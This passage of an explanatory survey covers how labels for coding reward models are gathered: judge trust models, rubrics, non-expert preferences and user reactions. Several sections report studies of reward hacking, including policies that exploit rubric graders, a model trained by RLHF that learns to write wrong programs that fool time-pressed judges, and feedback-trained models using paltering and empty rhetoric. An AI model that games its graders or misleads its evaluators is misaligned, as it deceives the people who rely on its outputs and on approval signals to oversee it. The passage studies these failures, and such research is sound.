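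### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a judge

Dawid and Skene's method produces labels, and a reward model then trains on them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, combine the two steps. Their method learns the reward model together with a trust value α for each judge:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k (r_A − r_B))

A positive α means the judge tends to agree with the scores. When α is zero, the judge's votes carry no information. A negative α means the judge tends to disagree with the scores, so the method inverts the votes and still learns from them. The judges don't need to label the same pairs.

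Suppose the developers' patch leads by 1 point and every engineer's trust, α, is 1, so the model predicts that each engineer has a 73% chance of preferring it. Ana's vote for it raises her trust in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while Carla's vote against it lowers hers in proportion to 0.73. If an engineer votes at random, the drops outweigh the rises until her trust is near zero. If Carla votes against the higher-scoring patch often enough, her trust becomes negative and her vote for CodeStory's patch counts in favour of the developers'.

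The votes alone can't determine whether the scores are the right way round, because reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. A policy trained on the reversed scores would learn to do the opposite of what was wanted. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable judges outnumber judges whose votes are reversed. When this was true in their simulated tests, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also trained better policies than the standard method on four simulated control tasks.

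Assuming that the majority is reliable is risky when faults are hidden. In the earlier example, 70% of hurried reviewers chose CodeStory's patch. If similar pairs made up most of the data, the method could learn to invert the votes of the few engineers who had read the library. A single trust value per judge also can't represent an engineer who judges database code very well but symbolic mathematics poorly.

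### A range of scores, or a score for each judge

The methods so far give each patch one score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces that score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Σ_s p_A(s) × P(B's rating is below s)

where p_A(s) is the probability that A gets rating s. The paper argues that this can separate uncertainty from disagreement. A wide spread of ratings would mean that the model is unsure, and several separate peaks would mean that the judges hold conflicting views.

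Pairwise votes give only weak evidence for such an interpretation. Suppose every engineer gives CodeStory's patch a 3, while two-thirds give the developers' patch a 4 and the rest give it a 2. The model predicts a 0.67 probability that an engineer will prefer the developers' patch. It makes the same prediction if everyone gives the developers' patch a 3, while two-thirds give CodeStory's patch a 2 and the rest give it a 4. Comparisons with other patches could help distinguish these cases, but a common misreading could also produce a second peak.

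The model's 32-billion-parameter version did well at picking preferred answers, averaging 74.2 over four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Those scores don't test whether two peaks correspond to two groups of judges. A variant that also trains on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" scored about the same, at 73.9. Such labels could still be useful for code, because they give the scale a fixed meaning, which comparisons between patches can't do.

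Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each person a separate reward. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a single reward model that always favours the majority disappoints 49% of them every time. Barreto and colleagues' model learns a set of features that all judges share and a weight on each feature for each judge:

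reward for judge h = w_h1 × feature 1 + w_h2 × feature 2 + …

Suppose the developers' patch is 1 point better on catching bad input and 1 point worse on simplicity. Ana's weights are 2 and 0.5, so the patch leads by 1.5 for her and the model predicts an 82% chance that she prefers it. Carla's weights are the reverse, so the chance that she prefers it is 18%. In practice the features have no names, because the model infers them from votes. Training requires a record of who cast each vote. For a new judge, the features stay fixed, and logistic regression can fit the weights from a few comparisons.

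This explains a split between experts, which 0.67 alone can't. But if Carla had merely overlooked this fault, it would also give her more patches that hide faults, so personal weights suit questions of standards better than questions of fact. Barreto and colleagues note that the same approach works for groups. In software the natural group is a project, because its maintainers have to keep working with the code. In their experiments with language models, the method beat or matched the alternatives, depending on how much the judges disagreed.

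### Replacing one verdict with many

Ana, Ben and Carla answered one broad question. A rubric would ask them several narrow ones, such as these:

- Can a user create the point (1, 2) in unevaluated mode?
- Does SymPy still reject an imaginary coordinate in that mode?
- Is the change easy to follow?

Both patches meet the requirement in the first question, but only the developers' patch meets the one in the second. If Carla agrees with Ana on both questions, the disagreement was about how much simplicity should count. If she gets the imaginary coordinate wrong, the disagreement came from a mistake that one test can correct. But much of the expertise now goes into writing the rubric, because an engineer who had not thought about imaginary coordinates would not have asked about them.

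*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 software tasks built around such rubrics. Senior engineers wrote the tasks, most of them set in companies' private code, along with 1,287 grading criteria. In one task, a user asks for a typo fix in a server configuration, and the rubric checks whether the agent warns that deploying the fix could replace a load balancer. An AI grader reads the agent's transcript, runs the code and judges each criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria marked as most important, and 54% of those test something other than whether the code works. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts.

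To check the grading, two engineers independently judged the same criteria on the same attempts, and they agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts. Three AI graders agreed with the reference engineer on 85% to 86%. These figures come from only five tasks and are probably too high, because whenever the AI graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it. This would tend to bring the engineers' verdicts closer to the AI graders' and to each other's. The three AI graders did not include the one the benchmark uses.

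Graders who agreed on most criteria didn't always agree on which of two attempts was better. The engineers agreed on 14 of 15 pairs. Gemini 4 Argon matched the reference engineer on 14, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on only 9, although Astra had agreed on 86% of the criteria. The gap could be chance with 15 pairs, but a grader can also agree on most criteria and miss the ones that decide which attempt is better.

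How a reward combines the criteria affects how much these disagreements matter. A typical task has about six pass-or-fail criteria. If two engineers had an 85% chance of agreeing on each one, independent of the others, they would agree on all six only 38% of the time. A reward equal to the share of criteria met is less sensitive to a single error, since one wrong verdict among 22, the median number per task, changes it by less than 5 percentage points.

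### Training on rubrics

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used that kind of reward. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing and scheduling. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 900 of these prompts, with a language model judging whether its responses met each criterion. On the remaining prompts, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two benchmarks from other teams. These results come from a single training run, and none of the prompts involved repairing software. Both this study and sudo L7 come from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data.

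In software, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined rubrics with tests. At each step of a bug fix, the agent proposed several actions, and a language model chose one using four human-written criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning from what the agent had learned, and avoiding errors. Huang and colleagues kept a trajectory for training only if its final patch passed the tests, however high its rubric score.

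The original model resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on trajectories chosen by tests alone raised this to 36.6%, and adding the rubrics raised it to between 39.3% and 42.6%, depending on how many actions the grader chose from and how often it chose. The trained agents also generally made fewer avoidable errors. But the grader could see the correct patch and the agent could not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of seeing the patch. A reward model for new bugs wouldn't have such a patch.

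In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explore the repository and write the rubric itself. When they used these rubrics to choose among one coding model's candidate patches, the chosen patches resolved 54.2% of tasks, at least 3.5 points more than with the other methods they compared. This avoids paying an expert for every task, but the agent may leave out the same hidden requirement that the patches miss. Mehta and colleagues cite a study that found human-written rubrics about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones when the same model applied both.

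Policies can also learn to exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and checked the training grader against three stronger models. With a weak grader on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common failure was crediting a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them, which is a reason to keep criteria narrow.

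Better grading solved only part of the problem. When the three reference models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out.

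Most of those rubrics were machine-generated, but a set written by physicians also put 76.1% of its weight on criteria that reward including something. A similar rubric for code could keep rewarding extra tests, options and comments until they made the patch unmaintainable. sudo L7 has some protection against this. When a user asked for a way to split donations in an app that already had one, Claude Opus 5.5 built a second system with 267 passing tests, but the rubric rewarded pointing to the existing feature instead.

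### Disagreement as evidence

Disagreement can reveal a faulty rubric criterion before anyone trains on the grades. Mehta and colleagues have each rubric author grade a sample answer by hand and compare the result with the AI judge's. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The author rewrote the criterion to define alliteration as repeated stressed consonants, and the judge's grade then matched the author's. Each author also edits the sample so that the correct verdict changes, then checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

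Experts can also disagree because a question has no single answer. A developer could use soft labels or project-specific weights for such questions and keep firm labels for questions of fact.

But a split doesn't identify who is right. If Ana and Ben had preferred CodeStory's patch and only Carla had found the fault, the vote would still be two to one, and majority vote and soft labels would favour the wrong patch. The more elaborate methods would recover the right answer only if they gave more weight to Carla's vote because of her record on other pairs. Unanimous judges can also be wrong. Kohli's nine models were right on 90.9% of the items where they all agreed, whereas independent judges would almost never have been wrong on such items.

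Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure each judge's accuracy, find mistakes the judges share and choose a voting rule. They tested a selector that used 100 trusted examples to choose the rule for each of eight factual-accuracy datasets, and it chose simple majority voting every time. The trusted answers may therefore be more useful than a sophisticated voting rule.

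## How far can non-expert preferences be trusted?

Few developers can pay three engineers like Ana, Ben and Carla to compare every pair of patches. People who can say which of two programs they prefer are much easier to find. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where visitors ask for a program, get one from each of two unnamed language models, try both and vote. In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 IP addresses. Visitors were not paid, but they could use the models for free.

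Such votes also reflect qualities that tests don't measure. One visitor asked for an event-planning app, created a trial event to see whether the form worked, then called the page boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 language models and found that correctness and how well a model follows instructions about the code together predict people's preferences much better than either does alone.

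Language models acting as judges don't fully reproduce these preferences. According to *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), model judges undervalue clear, explicit code when comparing code completions and overvalue explanation when comparing longer answers. The people in that study preferred answers that fitted their particular problem without explaining too much. A developer who wants a model that people like using needs to know these preferences, and users are the obvious source.

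### Rewarding what looks right

The worry is that a judge who can't see an error will reward whatever looks right. Suppose a judge notices the decisive error in a fraction d of pairs, and otherwise picks the output that looks better. If the better output also looks better in a fraction q of those remaining pairs, then

share of correct labels = d + (1 − d)q

If a judge notices only 30% of errors but the better output looks better 80% of the time, 86% of the labels are still correct, so preferences can work well even when judges miss most errors. With the same judge, 65% of labels are correct if looks are unrelated to quality (q = 0.5), and 44% are correct if the better output looks better only 20% of the time.

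As with tests, training can lower q even if the judge doesn't change. On a hard task, it may be easier for a policy to make a wrong answer look good than to find the right one.

### What happened when Wen and colleagues tested this

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect on two tasks with known answers. People judged a small language model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without being told which were which. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

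For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. The ten programming judges were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. They count as non-experts here only because they couldn't reliably check such programs in that time. Both groups had passed a trial round that screened out poor judges, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

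For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. For programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, their judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

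| Change after training | Reading, earlier verdicts | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reading reward, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. In programming, the wrong programs had become better at passing the particular checks that judges made, so the judges' mistakes weren't random. If they had been, the rise in the error rate would have multiplied the number of votes needed by about 19, according to the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule from earlier.

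In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program was wrong, and the judge easily spotted that it looked up earlier customers without first checking that there were any. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious slip and passed all five tests the judge wrote. The trained model's wrong programs also tended to be harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely more on their own simple tests. Judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

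Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with an oracle reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. The programming judges' confidence also better predicted whether a program worked. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the misleading behaviour.

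The same comparison also shows that approval can be a poor measure of correctness. Under the oracle reward, the model was right more often, but judges' approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer who compared the two training methods by approval alone could easily have kept the worse one.

### A replication that failed

Much of the reading result may come from flaws in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage each question was about. The policy saw only the beginning, which they estimated didn't contain enough information to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. Under these conditions, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly because it usually lacked the necessary information and the reward models couldn't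 recognize a correct answer.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the two reading rewards and did not repeat the study with human judges.

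Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limited information was part of the design. That design is a reasonable model of a judge who can't check anything (d = 0 in the formula above), but it can't show how often ordinary human feedback produces this effect. The corrected run is encouraging for non-expert preferences, because a reward model trained on the votes of ordinary chatbot users pushed the policy towards correct answers. Much of the reading ability may have come from the underlying language model, which would make this a case of weak-to-strong generalisation, where a model ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from.

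The programming result has held up better, though nobody in this exchange reran the experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The reward also never came from human votes. The experiment shows that a policy trained to pass shallow checks can fool skilled judges who are short of time, but it is weaker evidence that training on those judges' own votes would have produced such a policy.

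*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After training on feedback, the share of a model's responses that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The tasks weren't specialised technical work, so the results support the general worry but don't show how large the problem is for code.

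### When voters can run the program

The results from BigCodeArena look much better for non-experts. The site runs both models' programs and shows the outputs side by side, waiting until both are ready so that voters don't simply favour the faster model. Voters can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before they choose.

To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues took 470 of the 4,731 comparisons in which the models' code had been run and the conversation had lasted several turns. Two programmers with more than five years of experience ran all the code and voted again without seeing the original choice, taking up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time (kappa 0.61) and the other 86.0% (kappa 0.72). The programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.67). On this measure, replacing an original voter with an experienced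 programmer would have made little difference.

But the original voters weren't all non-experts. Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers, most of whom had programmed in Python for at least three years. They asked the volunteers for conversations of several turns and later kept that kind for analysis, so the volunteers may account for a large share of the votes checked. Separating the votes by experience would make the result more informative.

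The two programmers may also have shared the voters' mistakes, since they too judged the programs by trying them out. Visitors spent 30 seconds or less in 72% of the recorded sessions with a running program, and more than two minutes in only 5.5%. Half a minute is often enough to see that a game doesn't respond to the keyboard, but not to find a fault like the one in CodeStory's patch.

### Why the two results differ

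Being able to run the code matters less than what running it reveals. BigCodeArena's voters could run the code, but so could Wen and colleagues' programming judges, who still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

A visitor who asks for a photo gallery knows what they had in mind and can see most of it on the screen. An algorithmic program prints a number or a "yes". To find out whether it is wrong, a judge has to think of an input that exposes the fault and work out the right answer for it. The judge can't do either just by running the program. In the formula, q is high for a gallery because its looks are a good guide to its quality, but a judge can learn little about whether an algorithm works from how its output looks.

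It also matters whether a model has been optimised for its judges' approval. Wen and colleagues' second set of outputs came from a model trained against a reward chosen to resemble their judges' checks, whereas the ten models on BigCodeArena had not been trained on that site's votes. The 80–86% agreement on BigCodeArena is therefore more comparable to Wen and colleagues' results before training than to those after it. A policy trained on these votes might learn to produce pages that look impressive but have broken features.

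Even so, tools can make a large difference when the judge knows how to use them. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) showed this with language models as judges in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They built 310 pairs of solutions to competition-level problems from the same source as Wen and colleagues' programs. Each pair had a correct reference solution and one by GPT-4 that failed the tests. Judges that could only read the code picked the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

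A judge that merely failed to understand the code should score about 50%. By the formula, a score of 26% means that the wrong solution looked better to the judge in at least 74% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the judges were themselves OpenAI models, and language models tend to favour text like their own. Human judges wouldn't necessarily share that preference, so the below-chance figure shouldn't be applied to them directly.

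With a tool that wrote tests and ran the code, the judges no longer had to rely on how the code looked, and they were right about 71–72% of the time. Even GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models in the study, improved from 31% to 71%. But on simple coding tasks, where the stronger judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to 9%. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, the best judge without tools beat every judge with them.

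Giving models a program's output also helps most of them predict people's votes. On the BigCodeArena comparisons, where the model could choose either program or a tie, GPT-4o matched the human vote 54.6% of the time from the code alone and 63.8% with the output and screenshots as well. Most of the other models improved too, but InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. A reward model trained on votes about running programs should probably take the program's output as input, because otherwise it has to predict a preference without access to what caused it.

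### When more time doesn't help

Wen and colleagues' programming judges might have found many more errors with another hour. In other fields, a capable person can spend much longer and still not know enough. GPQA, a 2023 benchmark, tested this with 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later recognised as flawed.

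Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy on average. If people guess whenever they don't know, the non-experts' score of 34% means that they knew or found the answer to about 12% of the questions, and the experts' score of 65% means that they did so for about 53%. Choosing among four written answers is quite similar to what a preference judge does. A non-expert comparing two well-written explanations of one of these questions would mostly be judging the writing.

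GPQA probably exaggerates the usual gap between experts and non-experts, because its questions were written to be ones that outsiders couldn't answer. Many technical questions are easier to look up. The gap is even wider in GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, because it includes only those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that intelligent people with plenty of time can replace specialists. Specialists also make many mistakes on such questions, so one expert's answer isn't a safe label either.

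### Are automatic scorers already better?

If non-experts are this limited, a developer might do better to use an existing reward model or a language model as the judge. Gehrmann (2025) says in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that existing scorers already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality human labels can improve them further. The paper is a survey and position paper that relies on other people's studies for this claim.

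Findeis and colleagues compared non-expert annotators with AI judges on factual writing. They inserted factual errors into one answer in each pair of long answers. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest. GPT-4o judges with web search were right about 80% of the time, and one without search was right 78% of the time. These margins are small, but current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the gap has probably widened.

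Cheap labels could still correct the mistakes of a scorer that is more accurate than any one rater. Suppose the scorer is right on 85% of pairs and each rater on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. If one rater disagrees with the scorer, the odds that the scorer is right are (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.30 / 0.70), or about 2.4 to 1, so the developer should keep the scorer's answer. If three raters all disagree with the scorer, the odds fall to about 0.45 to 1, and the raters are more likely to be right.

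This works less well for hidden errors, which can fool all three raters and the scorer. Non-experts are likely to contribute more when they know something the scorer doesn't, such as what they meant by a vague request.

Gehrmann wants experts to give feedback when judging requires expertise, but he also says that reward models should reflect the preferences of the system's users, and that subjective qualities call for feedback from many kinds of people. A scorer's prediction that most users will like a page is wrong if most of them don't like it.

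### What to ask non-experts

Non-experts can give reliable labels when they can see what they are judging and the standard is their own. They can say whether a page is pleasant to use, whether a game responds properly, which chart is easier to read, or whether a program does what they asked on the examples they tried. Their reports of visible failures are often more useful than their preferences because an engineer can reproduce the failure.

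Non-experts can't reliably say whether a program is secure, handles inputs they haven't tried or will be easy to maintain. Some flaws become visible only later, to the engineers who work with the code. Explanations don't solve the problem. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which plain-language explanations helped inexperienced programmers understand and fix code, but also research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice even when the explanations were incorrect. A non-expert can say which of two explanations is clearer, but a developer shouldn't record that answer as a label for correctness.

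The wording of the question therefore matters as much as the choice of judge. A non-expert asked "Which patch is better?" may guess about things they can't see. In the SymPy case, a user could run CodeStory's patch and truthfully report that the error is gone. If an engineer supplied a point with an imaginary coordinate and explained that SymPy should reject it, the same user could test the patch on that point and see that the patch fails.

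## Can user reactions and code histories supply the labels?

A developer who asks a coding assistant to fix the SymPy error will judge its patch without intending to label it. She may accept it, rephrase the request, paste in a new error message or undo the change. If she keeps the patch, the project's version history records it and any later correction. Nobody has to pay for these judgements, and they come from people who need the code to work, which may not be true of visitors voting on a website. However, it is hard to tell what each reaction means.

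### Accepting and rejecting suggestions

The simplest reactions come from autocomplete. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains the model directly on these reactions, without a reward model. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then

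expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on other factors, including the suggestion's size.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes the editor less distracting but isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

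GitHub uses acceptance differently for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. A language model grades the suggestions during reinforcement learning, and GitHub then decides which version to release based on how often developers accept or hide suggestions. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the existing model before one succeeded. Acceptance remains a more independent check on the suggestion model because the model never trains on it.

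It is hard to tell how much such signals add. Dong (2024) claimed in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* that training on programmers' behaviour in the editor improved a completion model as much as doubling its size would. In another post, the same company, Augment Code, attributes a 1.3% gain to the method, compared with 1.5% from a better base model and 2.6% from showing the model the programmer's recent edits.

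### What silence means

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes some other edit. A programmer who stops to answer a message or types out the suggested code by hand therefore counts as having rejected the suggestion.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as an equation:

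observed reaction = satisfied × inclined to react

Both terms on the right are 0 or 1, so a missing reaction can come from an unhappy user or from a happy one who did nothing. Suppose that users are satisfied with 70% of answers. They copy half of the satisfactory answers to factual questions, but only 5% of the satisfactory answers in open conversation. Then 54% of the uncopied factual answers and 69% of the uncopied conversational ones are satisfactory. A developer who labelled every uncopied answer a failure would be wrong more often than right, and the labels would be systematically biased, most heavily against conversation.

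ImplicitRM trains two predictors together: s, the chance that the user is satisfied, and t, the chance that the user is inclined to react. An answer that got no reaction then counts as a success with weight s(1 − t) / (1 − st). The paper proves that this removes the bias if the weights are right, but the reactions alone determine only the product of s and t. For example, a satisfaction rate of 70% with a reaction rate of 50% predicts exactly the same data as 50% with 70%. The paper tests the method on simulated reactions, so we don't yet know how well it separates s from t for real users. Asking a random sample of users for direct ratings would help.

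### Labelling a conversation

Users of chat-based coding assistants reply in words, which gives a labeller more information. For the experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team collected sessions in which senior engineers at its company used a coding assistant for their daily work. The team removed the assistant's reasoning and long tool outputs, then had a language model, Qwen-Plus, label each round, meaning one user message and the assistant's complete response. The user's next message usually shows what they thought of that response.

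Under the main labelling rules, the model had to quote the user's words as evidence, choose "neutral" when a reaction was unclear, and judge separately whether the reaction was fair. If the assistant did what the user asked and the user still objected, the label would be negative but marked as unreasonable. Complaints could be explicit, such as "The height is still not restricted", or implicit, such as pasting in an error from code the assistant had just written.

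This produced 125,528 labelled trajectories containing 535,737 rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers tended to go straight to their next request. The labelling model assigned high confidence to 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones, so the neutral group probably includes a good deal of unspoken approval and some unspoken doubt.

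The complaints cover more kinds of problems than tests do. Errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of them and misunderstandings for 21.1%, but engineers also complained about omissions, unrequested changes, slow or roundabout work and poor communication. A test suite would rarely detect an unrequested change of colour scheme, for example.

The team gives two reasons to trust the labels. The labelling model judged 98.9% of user evaluations reasonable, and negative rounds made up an average of 60.8% of rounds in failed sessions and 7.6% in successful ones. But the same model made all of these judgements, so a consistent misreading would affect the results for both kinds of session.

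Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, show how serious such misreadings can be. They had GPT-5.4 extract developers' complaints from 20,574 coding sessions, also with quotations as evidence. When the model checked its 29,896 findings in a second pass, it kept only 53.9%. In some of the discarded cases it had objected to the agent's behaviour when the developer hadn't, and in others it had blamed the agent without seeing the relevant files. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining complaints genuine, so a second pass seems well worthwhile.

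Positive labels have a different weakness. In at least four of the eight examples that the Qwen Team prints, an engineer approves a plan, with words such as "do it", before the assistant has carried it out. That approval is evidence about the plan, but not about whether the resulting code works.

### Training on approved and rejected spans

The team first tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate every response in the sessions. It then varied how much each response counted. With weights of 1.2 for positive responses, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for negative, the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks rose from 41.8% to 44.4%. Reducing the negative weight to 0.5 lowered the score to 35.1%, and dropping negative responses gave 37.2%. A response that an engineer complained about may still contain much competent work.

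Reweighting can make the model imitate a bad response less, but it can't teach the model to avoid it. For that, the team used a version of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a training method that needs only good and bad labels rather than pairs. The team applied it to spans. A span is the stretch of output that answers one user request, and it takes its label from the user's reaction. For each positive or negative span, the method calculates

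r = sum over the span's tokens of [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under a frozen copy from before training. If r is positive, the model has become more likely to write that span. With z as a running average of r over all the spans, the loss is

- −λ₊ σ(β(r − z)) for a positive span,
- −λ₋ σ(−β(r − z)) for a negative span.

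Minimising this loss makes approved spans more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the average. The constants λ₊ and λ₋ weight the approved and rejected spans, and β sets how quickly the loss responds to r. Neutral spans keep the ordinary imitation loss.

The curve σ is steepest where r equals z and flattens on both sides. With the team's best setting, β = 0.01, a span 300 above or below the average gets 18% of the maximum push. This limits how far any one label can move the model, which is useful when some labels are wrong.

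On SWE-bench Verified, span-level KTO resolved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests how well agents follow instructions in a repository, span-level KTO reached 67.4%, but simple reweighting reached 67.0%. An AI judge rated the trained model's behaviour on unresolved SWE-bench Verified tasks 34.5% better for efficiency and 26.5% better for communication.

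Every method used the same training conversations, so the comparison isolates the value of the reaction labels from that of the conversations. The team compared each method's best checkpoint, which can favor the method with more settings to tune. Aone-bench belongs to the company whose engineers supplied the data. If its tasks resemble those engineers' daily work, that may explain why the gain was largest on that benchmark.

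### Would a reward model have worked?

The Qwen Team chose not to train a reward model on these labels, although one could have scored new trajectories with little effort. The team argued that users' intentions are too varied for a fixed model to capture and that a stronger policy would exploit whatever the model missed. With span-level KTO, the policy learns only from reactions to responses that users have already seen, so it has no reward model to exploit.

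This is a good argument against training for a long time with a fixed reward model, but it applies less to other designs. The Qwen Team's own labels also simplify what users wanted, because a language model sorted each reply into one of three categories. They too go out of date as the policy changes. The team addresses this by continuing to collect new conversations, which a developer could also use to update a reward model.

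Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, did train a reward model on real work. They divided 38,241 conversations with the coding agent OpenHands into segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. One label was whether the project merged the resulting pull request. The other was code survival:

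survival = lines from the segment still in the final merged change / lines the segment wrote

Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% a survival label. OpenAI's o3 marked every segment for up to 24 features, such as skipped tests or a frustrated user, so that the rest could be used too. The reward model, called a critic, learned to predict these features along with the outcome.

The best critic predicted code survival with an AUC of 0.69. Critics trained only on benchmark runs labelled by tests scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. On 148 SWE-bench tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, the best critic's choice among eight attempts passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

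Some of that gain may come from recognising which model wrote an attempt, since half of the attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half from Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it beat a random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

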